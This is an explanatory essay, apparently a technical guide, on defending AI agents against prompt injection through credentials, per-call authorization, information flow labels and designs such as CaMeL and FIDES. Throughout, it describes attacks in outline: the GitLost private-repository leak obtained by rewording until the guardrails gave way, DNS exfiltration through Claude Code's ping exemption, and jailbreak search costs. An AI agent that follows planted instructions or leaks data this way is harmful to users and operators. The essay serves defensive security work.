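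An upper bound on the rate of successful injections applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces many requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful injections. Treating all 720 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.4%. But repeated runs of one scenario probably tend to have similar results, and counting each scenario once gives a bound of 4.2%. Johann Rehberger, who found the ChatGPT memory flaw, then tried a targeted attack and succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The two results don't conflict, because his attack was not among the 72 scenarios.

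A large set of attacks can also have little variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained one copy of the model on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. The copy trained on the larger set did worse against three new attacks, which hijacked at most 19 of 40 tasks, compared with at most 11 for the other copy.

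The sample is small, but three of the four setups in the study showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute it partly to the tools rewording one trick, so the larger collection had many more attacks but little more variety. A thousand rewordings of one attack may therefore provide little more evidence for an upper bound than a single trial. The team's own training method rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a public benchmark. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the team had picked because they were known weak spots.

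When testers find no attack, they can avoid overstating the result by reporting how much effort they spent. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release, describes a search for jailbreaks that would work on most harmful requests in a field. Finding one for Grok 4.5 cost about $58. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the testers concluded that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,200. A shop could compare that figure with what an attacker stands to gain, although a better method might cost less.

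### The case for relying on a robust model

One can seriously argue that a sufficiently robust model is enough security for many uses, because fixed workflows have no judgement. If a workflow pastes issue titles into a shell script, an attacker who finds a working title will succeed every time, whereas a model reading the same title might detect something odd and refuse. If a model sees support tickets together, it could also detect that 20 customers with similar names have all reported late parcels in identical words. The shop's original workflow would pay each of them, provided the parcels were late.

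People are not perfectly reliable either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists several ways they weaken a system: users approve requests they don't understand, administrators set permissions too loosely, and developers introduce bugs. If the shop gave its tickets back to staff, some would fall for a convincing story about a cracked mug. The fair comparison is between the model's error rate and theirs, and companies already rely on human judgement without demanding a proof.

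Progress has also been quick. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI has trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses before release, and according to its *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. That may be partly because the tests are easy, but the fall in success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark is harder to dismiss.

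All of this lowers the frequency of successful attacks, but it does not limit the harm one success can do, which depends on the agent's tools and credentials. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts a month, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the shop should expect two successes a month. If the harness caps refunds at 50 euros and each success yields one refund, the expected monthly loss is at most 100 euros, which the shop might accept. If the agent can refund any amount, the loss could be far larger. A model ten times as robust would reduce expected successes to 0.2 a month, but there would still be an 18% chance of at least one each month, and it could cost the shop as much as before.

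Comparing agents with staff leads to the same conclusion. Shops trust employees with refunds, but usually only up to a limit, with a manager approving anything larger. These limits exist because honest and competent people make mistakes. Models also differ from staff in ways that favour an attacker. An employee who gets the same strange request 50 times will probably mention it to someone, while an agent that starts each ticket with a fresh prompt has no record of the previous 49. Thousands of companies may also run copies of the same model, so an attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent and then use the attacks that work on any of those companies.

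Model robustness matters most where the harness has no rule to apply, as with the cracked mug. A model that is hard to fool will judge the customer's claim better, and the harness can still limit the loss from a wrong judgement.

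## Credentials and permission for each action

The payment service accepts any refund request that carries the shop's key, no matter whose text led the model to propose it. So how much a customer can gain by steering the agent depends on which credential the harness uses and what it checks first.

### On whose behalf the agent acts

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account, which belongs to the agent and has the same permissions whoever is using it. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes a company assistant that helps developers and has this kind of account, with access to proprietary source code and internal services. An employee with no access to a repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents. Anyone who can talk to the assistant can therefore bypass the company's access rules, even when the assistant works as designed. If the assistant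 also reads text from outside the company, an outsider who steers it through that text can use the account's full permissions, which cover whatever any employee might need.

A delegated token carries the permissions of the user who made the request, so the agent cannot exceed them. But an agent steered by an attacker can still use all of that access, which for most people is far more than any one task requires. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a case from May 2025 in which an agent could read every repository its user could. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that an issue filed in a public repository could make the agent disclose private information about its user. No permission check failed, because the user was entitled to read all the repositories involved.

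A short-lived token for one task is narrower still, much like the recipe-specific tokens in Decoupled-IFTTT. The shop could issue a token that expires after an hour and lets the agent read one order and refund at most its price. A steered agent might refund that order wrongly, but it could not read or refund anyone else's. The harness should take the order from the account the customer logged in with, and the token's limits must not come from the ticket. If the model picks an order number out of the message and the harness issues a matching token, a customer can get access to a neighbour's order by naming it.

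Goel points out that narrow tokens need infrastructure to manage them and can complicate legitimate work. They also require the connected service to offer narrow scopes, and IFTTT's partners often did not. A short token lifetime mostly helps against someone who copies the token and uses it later, and does not prevent misuse while the task is running.

Keeping a credential out of the agent's reach prevents the agent from copying it. In a small experiment by Goel, an agent built on GPT-5.1 behaved unsafely in all ten runs in an environment that contained secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that isolates the agent in its own container and routes its tool calls through a gateway in a separate, trusted container. An agent can still misuse a credential it never sees, so the credential's permissions matter just as much behind a gateway.

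### GitLost

In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed an attack on an agent that had much broader access than its job required. *GitLost*, the company's own account by Levi, describes the attack. The target was GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets maintainers write a job in plain English and have an agent carry it out inside GitHub Actions. Levi's workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

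The attacker only had to open an issue in the organization's public repository. Levi worded it as a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent then fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi tried variations until one added word led the model to comply.

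Noma ran the test on its own repositories, so the test shows that the configuration is dangerous but not how many organizations use it. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that read-only access is the product's default. Read-only access would not have helped here, because it stops an agent from changing code, and the harm came from reading a file and then using a comment tool that the agent was supposed to have.

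A token limited to the public repository would have made the same GitHub issue harmless, even though the model will sometimes follow a stranger's request. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that the flaw has no code fix, which is fair as a description of the model but misleading about the workflow. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma's advice includes giving agents only the permissions they need and limiting what they can publish when they answer issues. Noma also proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when The Next Web wrote its report.

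According to GitHub's documentation, the agent's GitHub tools cover every repository the token can access unless the maintainer restricts them with a setting. A maintainer who supplies a broad token and forgets this setting therefore gives the agent access to the whole organization. GitHub made the product generally available on October 28, 2026, and Rojas reports that the release added enclaves designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

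### Permission to use a tool and permission for this call

A narrow credential limits which systems and records an agent can reach, but any credential that lets the agent do its job also permits many harmful calls. The harness therefore needs its own rules, which come in two kinds that developers often confuse.

Capability gating limits in advance which tools the agent can call. The shop's agent has a refund tool but no tool for changing prices, so no ticket can make it change a price. Gating is useful even when nobody is attacking. Another of Goel's scenarios required only reading and writing files, but the agent used its shell in four out of ten runs because it was available.

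Per-call authorization decides whether a tool call is allowed, given its arguments and context. A refund of 20 euros on the customer's own order may be fine, while a refund of 2,000 euros on a stranger's order is not, even though both use the same tool. Checking arguments against a schema is not enough, because an attacker's account number is also a string of the right length.

The shop's original workflow in effect had per-call authorization, because its second step checked the delivery date and the price before the refund step could run. When the shop replaced the workflow with an agent, it kept the refund operation but moved the check into the model's instructions.

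In a June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic examined whether common software for building agents puts such a check back. The audit covers LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code to see whether, after the model produces a tool call, any code checks the concrete values before the tool runs and blocks the call if the check fails.

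All three provide capability gating, and none checks the values by default:

- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool by the name the model gave, usually check the shape of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these are not a mandatory veto. They can also add a step that asks a person to approve.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets an error message, and nothing records a security event.
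- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit** has a fixed list of permitted actions and uses a key whose scope the merchant can restrict. Within those limits it forwards the model's values for the amount, the customer and other fields. The audit did not cover the internals of Stripe's remote server, which may check more.

To confirm the finding, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's ordinary code ran the call against a simulated payment system, and the payout account changed. A similar test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

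Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a vulnerability in the frameworks or claim a CVE. The defaults leave authorization to the integrator, the developer who connects the framework to real systems. This division of labour is defensible because LangChain has no information about which accounts belong to the shop. The developer can also write the check inside the refund tool, which is ordinary code. But someone then has to remember to add a check to every new tool, and the framework runs unchecked calls without warning. A framework could instead block any tool that moves money until the developer has supplied a policy.

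### A payout call with the wrong account

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, is a short program that sits between the model and the tools. It receives the proposed call, some trusted context and a policy that the operator wrote, and it returns a decision without consulting any model. In simplified form:

```
decide(call, context, policy):
    if call.name is not in policy.tools:            deny (scope)
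    rule = policy.tools[call.name]
    for each argument that has a list of allowed values:
        if the value is not on the list:            deny (authorization)
    if the tool moves money:
        if the amount is not a finite number
        from 0 to rule.ceiling:                     deny (money)
    if the tool has side effects and requires a key,
    and context contains no idempotency key:        deny (idempotency)
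    allow
    on any error:                                   deny (error)
```

Suppose a prompt injection in an email leads the model to propose sending a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The policy lists the tool for changing payout accounts, so the call passes the scope check. But the policy allows only one value for the account argument, the merchant's verified account. The injection cannot change that value, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs.

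A refund would continue to the money check, which accepts an amount only if it lies within the range. This is safer than refusing amounts above the ceiling, because programs have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for which every such comparison is false. NaN is therefore never "above the ceiling", and an early version of ScopeGate let it through. An idempotency key marks repeated requests as the same request, so that a loop or a retry does not pay twice. ScopeGate requires the key to come from trusted context and not from the model. The algorithm keeps no record of past keys, so the payment service still has to detect repeats.

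Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared calls designed to evade its checks through invisible characters, lookalike letters, wrong data types and similar tricks. ScopeGate denied them all. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 rewrote its attack over 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate denied. The remaining rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones, which ScopeGate allowed.

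Zero successes in 29 attempts would be weak evidence that a language model is secure. It is stronger evidence for ScopeGate, because the program gives the same answer every time and anyone can read its code. The remaining risk is a bug that the tests missed, as the NaN case showed. The evidence that ScopeGate allows legitimate work is weaker. It refused none of ten legitimate calls, but if those calls were independent, the upper bound on its false refusal rate would still be 26%.

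ScopeGate is also limited by what its rules can express. As printed, it has no cumulative limit. With a ceiling of 50 euros per refund, a steered agent could refund 49 euros on each of 40 tickets, for a total of 1,960 euros, and every call would pass. ScopeGate denies tools by default but not arguments, so if the policy omits a list for an argument, it accepts any value. It also cannot recognize a wrong value that the policy permits. For example, it would allow a refund of 49 euros for a parcel that arrived on time, or a payout to the wrong one of two verified accounts.

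### Where the policy comes from

A list of allowed accounts protects the merchant only if the attacker cannot add to it. If the model wrote the list after reading the email, the text that changed the proposed account could also change the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation and that no part of it come from a model's output at any stage, even indirectly. The harness can still generate some lists automatically. For example, when a ticket arrives, it can query the shop's database for that customer's orders and permit refunds on those alone.

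This works because the shop knows what its agent is for. A workflow's author can do better by deriving the permissions from the steps. Permissions are harder to set in advance for an open-ended assistant. Suppose its user asks it to pay the plumber's invoice. The correct account number is printed on the invoice but isn't on any list made beforehand. The invoice is also the document that an attacker would forge. A policy that allows only known payees blocks the task, while a policy that accepts the account on the invoice lets whoever wrote the invoice decide where the money goes. The user can confirm the account, but then the assistant has saved only part of the work.

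One response is to generate a policy for each request from the user's own words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the difficulty of doing this to a semantic gap. People state rules such as "do not share sensitive data", but a reference monitor checks file reads and network connections, and nothing in those operations defines "sensitive". Operating systems narrow the gap with layers, so that the kernel controls which files a browser can write and the browser controls which cookies a website receives. An agent has no such layers between the user's sentence and the tool call.

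Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. `ping` first looks up the computer's name, so an injected instruction could leak a secret by putting it in that name. The approval rule was sensible, but the list of commands exempt from it wrongly included `ping`.

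A translation is correct if the formal policy agrees with the sentence in every situation the agent can reach. According to the paper, nobody can check this directly because the sentence is ambiguous, so any automatic check is probabilistic. Using a model to write the policy, or to approve calls as they happen, puts an unpredictable component inside the trusted computing base.

The loss may be tolerable in practice. The Progent system enforces written rules on an agent's tool calls. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports that attacks on Progent succeeded 1.0% of the time on one benchmark and 3.9% on another when a model generated the rules, and never when people wrote them. These are benchmark averages, so they don't show what an attacker who targets the rule-writing step could achieve. Progent automatically applies rule changes that only remove permissions, but requires explicit approval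 for any change that adds them. A model can therefore help restrict itself, and an injection that corrupts it can at worst block legitimate work, unless the person approving new permissions makes a mistake.

### Dropping to the writer's privileges

David C repeats a rule of thumb that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it processes. Under this rule, nobody has to predict what permissions the agent will need. The operator instead determines what the writer of the text could do without the agent, often by checking existing access controls.

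The rule would have prevented GitLost from disclosing private data. Anyone can read a public repository and comment on its issues, so an agent handling a stranger's issue would have kept those two abilities but lost its access to private repositories.

For the shop, the result depends on what its customers may do. They can view their own orders and ask for a refund, but they cannot grant one. The agent could therefore look up the order, draft a reply and submit a refund request, which ordinary code or a member of staff would decide. If the shop wants the agent to grant refunds, it can give customers more authority. For example, it could let any customer claim up to 20 euros a year on their word alone, and the agent could then grant those claims. Under this rule, the shop has to state how much it is willing to lose to a customer who lies.

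Applying the rule strictly is harder than it sounds:

- The harness must know who wrote the text. An email from an employee may contain a paragraph that the employee copied from a stranger.
- When the prompt contains text from several people, the agent should have only the privileges that all of them share, and these may be too few to do anything useful.
- The privileges have to stay low for as long as the text remains in the prompt, which in the usual agent loop means until the end of the run.
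- Dropping privileges does not remove what the agent has already read. If it opens a private file and then a stranger's issue, it can still post the file's contents in a comment.

A list of permissions therefore isn't enough to implement the rule. The harness would also have to track what is already in the prompt.

GitHub has built a variant of this rule that keeps the agent's privileges and removes the untrusted text instead. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes ranking content by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then content from other contributors, and then content from people with no history in the project. GitHub's documented default for public repositories admits only content at the collaborator level or above,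 so an agent that read issues through these filtered tools would not see an outsider's issue.

The filtering suits an agent that summarizes the maintainers' own discussions. But an agent that sorts new bug reports has to read what strangers write, and GitHub's documentation gives such agents as a reason to turn the filtering off. Lower privileges matter most for these agents.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

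An agent can also pass part of its work to another agent. The shop's support agent might ask a second agent to check a parcel with the courier. If the second agent receives the same credentials, an attacker who plants instructions on the courier's tracking page could also reach the refund tool.

OAuth has an extension, Token Exchange, which can record that one program is acting for another, which is acting for a user. As Muruaga explains, this identifies everyone in the chain but does not make the permissions shrink along it, and a token carries no memory of what its holder has already done. *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, proposes software outside the model that does both. It describes an agent's authority as a scope with four parts:

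*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

*R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action, *D* the classes of data, and *X* the pairs of actions that it may not combine in one session. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the delegator's scope with the scope for the new agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The new agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes and inherits every prohibition from either. If the support agent may read and refund one order, and the courier role may read orders and tracking pages, the courier agent can read that one order. It cannot issue refunds or open tracking pages, because each of those permissions appears in only one scope. An agent that delegates must therefore hold every permission its helpers will need.

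Budgets work similarly. The session starts with limits on, for example, the number of delegations, irreversible effects and total potential damage. Whatever earlier agents have used counts against each new agent's limits. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can damage therefore never grows from one delegation to the next, though it stays the same if the new agent's role is as broad as the delegator's. The proof covers only a single chain of delegations. If one agent delegates to two others at once, they must share a budget, or each could use all that remains.

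Muruaga tested the design by assuming that the attacker had already manipulated the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The controls reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the kind of task, to zero. The success rate of attempts to manipulate records, for example by adding a calendar event, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's real task, so the software could not distinguish them from legitimate calls.

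On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the software's protection depended heavily on the written prohibitions. With the full set, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but after Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair, 39.9% succeeded. Another 510 attacks each tried to do harm through one permitted action, and 60.4% succeeded even with the full set because the design does not examine argument values. ScopeGate examines them but does not track earlier calls. An operator would want both designs, and the shop needs Muruaga's running totals to stop the 40 refunds of 49 euros.

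The controls also interfered with legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, agents completed the user's task 13.9 percentage points less often under the strict settings. Simulated human approval of high-impact actions reduced the loss to 8.6 points. All 99 delegation tests, each with two to eight steps, came out as expected from the design, but Muruaga wrote both the tests and the software. By design, the software keeps no record of a session after it ends, so an attacker can have an agent read a file in one session and send it in the next.

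### What the Model Context Protocol covers

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, which has authorization rules based on OAuth. In the November 2025 revision of the MCP specification, these rules are optional and apply to tool servers that communicate over HTTP. A server on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from its environment. Under the OAuth rules, a client requesting a token must name the server the token is for. That server must reject tokens meant for other servers, and it must not forward the client's token to another service.

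These rules establish which program may use which server on whose behalf, which prevents the kind of confused deputy Hardy described. Without them, a server might accept a token that the user granted for a different server, and it could not tell whom the user had authorized. The rules do not cover the content of a call, so an agent can comply with all of them and still disclose its user's private repositories, as in the case Willison described.

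MCP offers a convenient place for the missing checks. Muruaga suggests enforcing the policy in a gateway through which every tool call passes, and GitHub's agentic workflows already send MCP traffic through one. The gateway must be the agent's only route to the services it uses. If the shop's agent also has a shell, network access and a copy of the payment key, it can call the payment service directly and bypass the gateway's refund limit.

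## Keeping untrusted data from steering actions and private data from leaving

Even if every call passes through a gateway, the shop's agent can look up one customer's order and email the details to another customer. A check that examines one call at a time cannot connect the email to the lookup.

### Two permitted steps that add up to a leak

The `ping` flaw in Claude Code combined two such steps: reading a file of secrets and looking up a domain name that contained one of them. The domain name system (DNS) forwards each lookup to the server responsible for that name, so an attacker who runs the server receives the secret. OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4.

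`ping` changes nothing on the machine, so it looks much safer than a command that deletes files. Removing it from the list closes this route, but any other exempt command that contacts outside computers could reopen it.

Elad Meged of Novee Security found a similar error across two stages of Anthropic's GitHub pipeline for Claude Code. One stage approved a command because it looked safe, and the next published the command's output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. Anthropic patched each finding, and Meged used the patches to work out where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, so a firewall that blocked unknown addresses would not have stopped him. This is his own account, and his company sells automated security testing,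 but the design error is easy to recognize from his description.

Meged's remedy is to check again at the point where data is used. A read-only command is harmless while its output stays in the agent's prompt, but not if a later stage posts it publicly. In the shop, the harness would have to inspect each email just before sending it. To detect an address from somebody else's order, it would need a record of where the data came from, which an ordinary harness doesn't keep.

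### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer can spot many dangerous agents by checking what they are able to do, without tracing any data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate externally. Even a tool that loads an image or offers the user a link to click can communicate externally, because the web address can carry data out. Vendors usually respond to a reported leak by blocking the channel the data left through, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's memory flaw. But people who connect tools through MCP can combine all three abilities using tools that are harmless separately, and no vendor can stop them.

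The shop's agent has all three abilities. Limiting its emails to the address on the ticket's order would not remove its ability to send data to an attacker, because the attacker may be the customer who receives the reply. Restricting lookups to that customer's orders would help more, because the agent would then have nobody else's data to disclose.

The trifecta misses the undeserved refund, in which the shop loses money and no private data leaves. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that his rule covers only data theft and welcomes a broader one from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

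- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without a person approving its actions or some other reliable check. Meta's example is a bot that manages an inbox. Its developer could let it read only emails from trusted senders (dropping A), give it no real data (dropping B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (restricting C). An agent's properties may also change partway through a task. For example, it could research a topic on the open web and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate first.

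The rule correctly requires supervision for the shop's agent. But it permits A with C, and that pair can do damage without B. Suppose the shop has another agent that reads public product reviews and hides abusive ones. It sees no private data, yet a rival's review could make it hide every favourable review on the site. Willison objected in an addition to his post that untrusted input combined with the power to change things is not safe. If the review page counts as a sensitive system, the agent does have B, but then nearly anything worth changing is sensitive, and the rule forbids A with C in practice.

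An agent that combines B and C can also go wrong without an attacker. Meta describes a coding agent that works on production systems and reads only material from trusted authors. It satisfies the rule but could still delete a database by mistake. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the dangers its rule does not address, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

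Both rules depend on what an agent can do, regardless of what it has done in a given run. Under them, the shop's agent is equally suspect whether it has read one order or 500. The harness has to track the data to tell these cases apart.

### Labels for secrecy and integrity

Information flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data may go and what it may influence. A secrecy label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who may have written or influenced it.

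Trigger-action recipes are the simplest case, because each joins one source to one destination. A recipe that copies private calendar entries to a public web page breaks secrecy. Integrity is broken if a recipe unlocks a door whenever a comment contains a certain word, because strangers can write comments. Both recipes may run as their author intended. Surbatovich and colleagues (2017) labelled IFTTT's triggers and actions to look for such flows, and *If This Then What?* later examined how recipes can send private data to the wrong place. Since a recipe's trigger and action are fixed, a platform can compare their labels before the recipe runs.

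An agent combines data from many sources as it works, so its harness also needs a rule for combining labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set one out in their description of FIDES, an experimental agent built at Microsoft. Let *W* be the set of people who may have influenced some data and *R* the set of people who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the label

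(*W*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*W*₂, *R*₂) = (*W*₁ ∪ *W*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

When an agent combines two pieces of data, anyone who influenced either piece may have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both pieces are allowed to read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla are allowed to read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan another, only Ben and Carla are allowed to read a summary of the two.

A reference monitor can then apply two policies to each tool call. The integrity policy allows a consequential call, such as a refund, only if everyone in *W* is trusted. The secrecy policy allows a call to send data only if every recipient is in *R*. With the secrecy policy alone, an injection can still determine the agent's next call, but it cannot make the agent send data to anyone who lacks permission to read it. If only the integrity policy applies, the agent may disclose something private, but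 only when nothing untrusted has influenced it, so its user probably wanted the disclosure.

### Why everything soon becomes restricted

In ordinary code, software can track which variables affect a result. If a program calculates a refund from the price in the database, the customer's message doesn't affect the result, so its label need not apply. In a model, however, every token in the prompt can affect the output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, tracking labels through a model is still an unsolved problem, so the only safe assumption is that an output carries the labels of everything in the prompt, with all their restrictions combined.

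Suppose a staff member asks the shop's agent to handle two tickets and then tell the courier to collect parcels at nine tomorrow.

| Step | New data: who influenced it; who may read it | Whole prompt afterwards: who influenced it; who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The request: shop; anyone | Shop; anyone |
| 1. Read Ana's ticket | Ana; Ana and the shop | Shop and Ana; Ana and the shop |
| 2. Look up Ben's order | Shop and Ben; Ben and the shop | Shop, Ana and Ben; the shop only |
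| 3. Email the courier | None | The monitor blocks the call |

The email would have contained only a time that the shop itself supplied. The monitor still blocks it under both policies, because two customers may have influenced the call and the courier isn't allowed to read either customer's data. By the third step, the policy meant to stop leaks also keeps the agent from replying to Ana, because the agent's prompt now includes Ben's order.

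Starting each ticket with a fresh prompt would keep Ana's and Ben's labels apart, and a separate session could write to the courier. Dividing work among agents extends the same idea. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation without a language model to measure how much this division can limit the spread of labels. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive, and distributed the calls among five agents connected in different ways. An agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task. The researchers then counted the calls that involved the sensitive label.

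The fewest calls were labelled when agents could pass data directly to whichever agent needed it. With four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of labelled calls by about five percentage points compared with direct connections. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents also helped, as did adding agents. But the number of links to monitor grows quickly, from ten with five fully connected agents to 190 with 20. None of the designs stopped the label from spreading. The simulation assumed that every exposure matters and counted labelled calls without testing whether a real policy would have blocked them. It is therefore better evidence of how restrictions accumulate under the cautious rule than of how much work a company would lose.

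### Declassification and endorsement

An operator can recover some of the lost work by making controlled exceptions. Declassification permits a specified release of secret data. For example, the shop could give the courier a customer's delivery address but not the customer's message. Endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. The shop could endorse an order number from a ticket once its own code confirms that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in.

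An attacker could exploit any exception, so untrusted text must not be able to create one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified signature on a document could justify a less restrictive label, but a signature only establishes who wrote the document, so its contents may still be unsafe. A person can approve exceptions as they arise, but this means more interruptions.

FIDES can make exceptions based on how much information a value can hold. Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The agent gives the emails to a separate model that has no tools, and software restricts that model's answer to yes or no. The agent then reads the answer, which still derives from untrusted text. But an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single bit, so a policy may allow the agent to act on the answer.

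This limits the attacker to choosing between outcomes that the designer has already accepted. The limit protects a calendar well but is weak for refunds, where a dishonest customer may want one of the permitted answers, such as "yes" to whether a mug arrived cracked. Several small answers can also disclose a secret together. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to disclose a six-digit code, so a policy that permits each bit separately also needs a limit on the total.

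### CaMeL

CaMeL avoids much of the accumulation by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the steps. Google DeepMind published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to pair a privileged model with a quarantined one, and he welcomed it after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

Take the user who asks an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice. In simplified form, CaMeL's planner might write:

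```
invoice = find_email(sender="plumber", subject="invoice")
details = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The work then proceeds as follows.

1. The planner, a model, receives the user's request and writes the program. It has not seen the invoice, so nothing in the invoice can add a step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email in the variable `invoice` along with a label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of agents and information flow, describes CaMeL's labels as a set of sources that have influenced a value and a set of components that may read it.
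3. The interpreter passes the invoice to the quarantined model, which has no tools. An injection can make this model return the wrong account number, but not make it call anything.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in `details` with the invoice's label attached. The planner never sees the answer.
5. Before running `pay`, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against a policy. If the policy requires an account from the user's own list of payees, the label shows that this one came from an email, and the interpreter doesn't make the payment on its own authority.

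Each variable has its own label, so reading the invoice does not restrict the rest of the program. If the next line sent the user's partner a reminder about dinner, the invoice's label would not affect it. In the shop's trace, labeling each variable separately would let the email to the courier go out, because its text came only from the request.

A later comparison suggests that the separation alone can stop attacks that try to make an agent perform a different task. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL and a newer system, ELBA, on the part of the AgentDojo benchmark that simulates Slack. AgentDojo's attacks are of this kind, and every model tested resisted all 105 with either system, even with the policy checks turned off. A planner that never reads the injected text would not include the attacker's task in its plan. A forged invoice with a false account number leaves the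 task unchanged, so stopping it depends on the policy checks.

CaMeL therefore doesn't stop false data from entering a step already in the plan. The planner also can't write a program for a task whose steps depend on text it hasn't read. "Do everything on my to-do list" is such a task, because the list might call for any of the assistant's tools.

The support desk has a more basic problem, because CaMeL starts with a trusted request and the shop's requests come from customers. If the planner reads the ticket, an injection can change the program it writes. If the planner sees only the shop's instructions, it will write much the same program for every ticket, and the shop could save money by reusing one program and dropping the planner. A language model would still be useful in the quarantined role, turning the customer's description into a reason code that the program can check.

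### The price in completed tasks

FIDES gives its planner more freedom. When a tool returns data that would add restrictions to the prompt, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool or have a quarantined model answer questions about the contents. It can also open the variable, but the restrictions apply to the prompt from that point on.

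Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared FIDES with an ordinary agent that puts everything into one prompt. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
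| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

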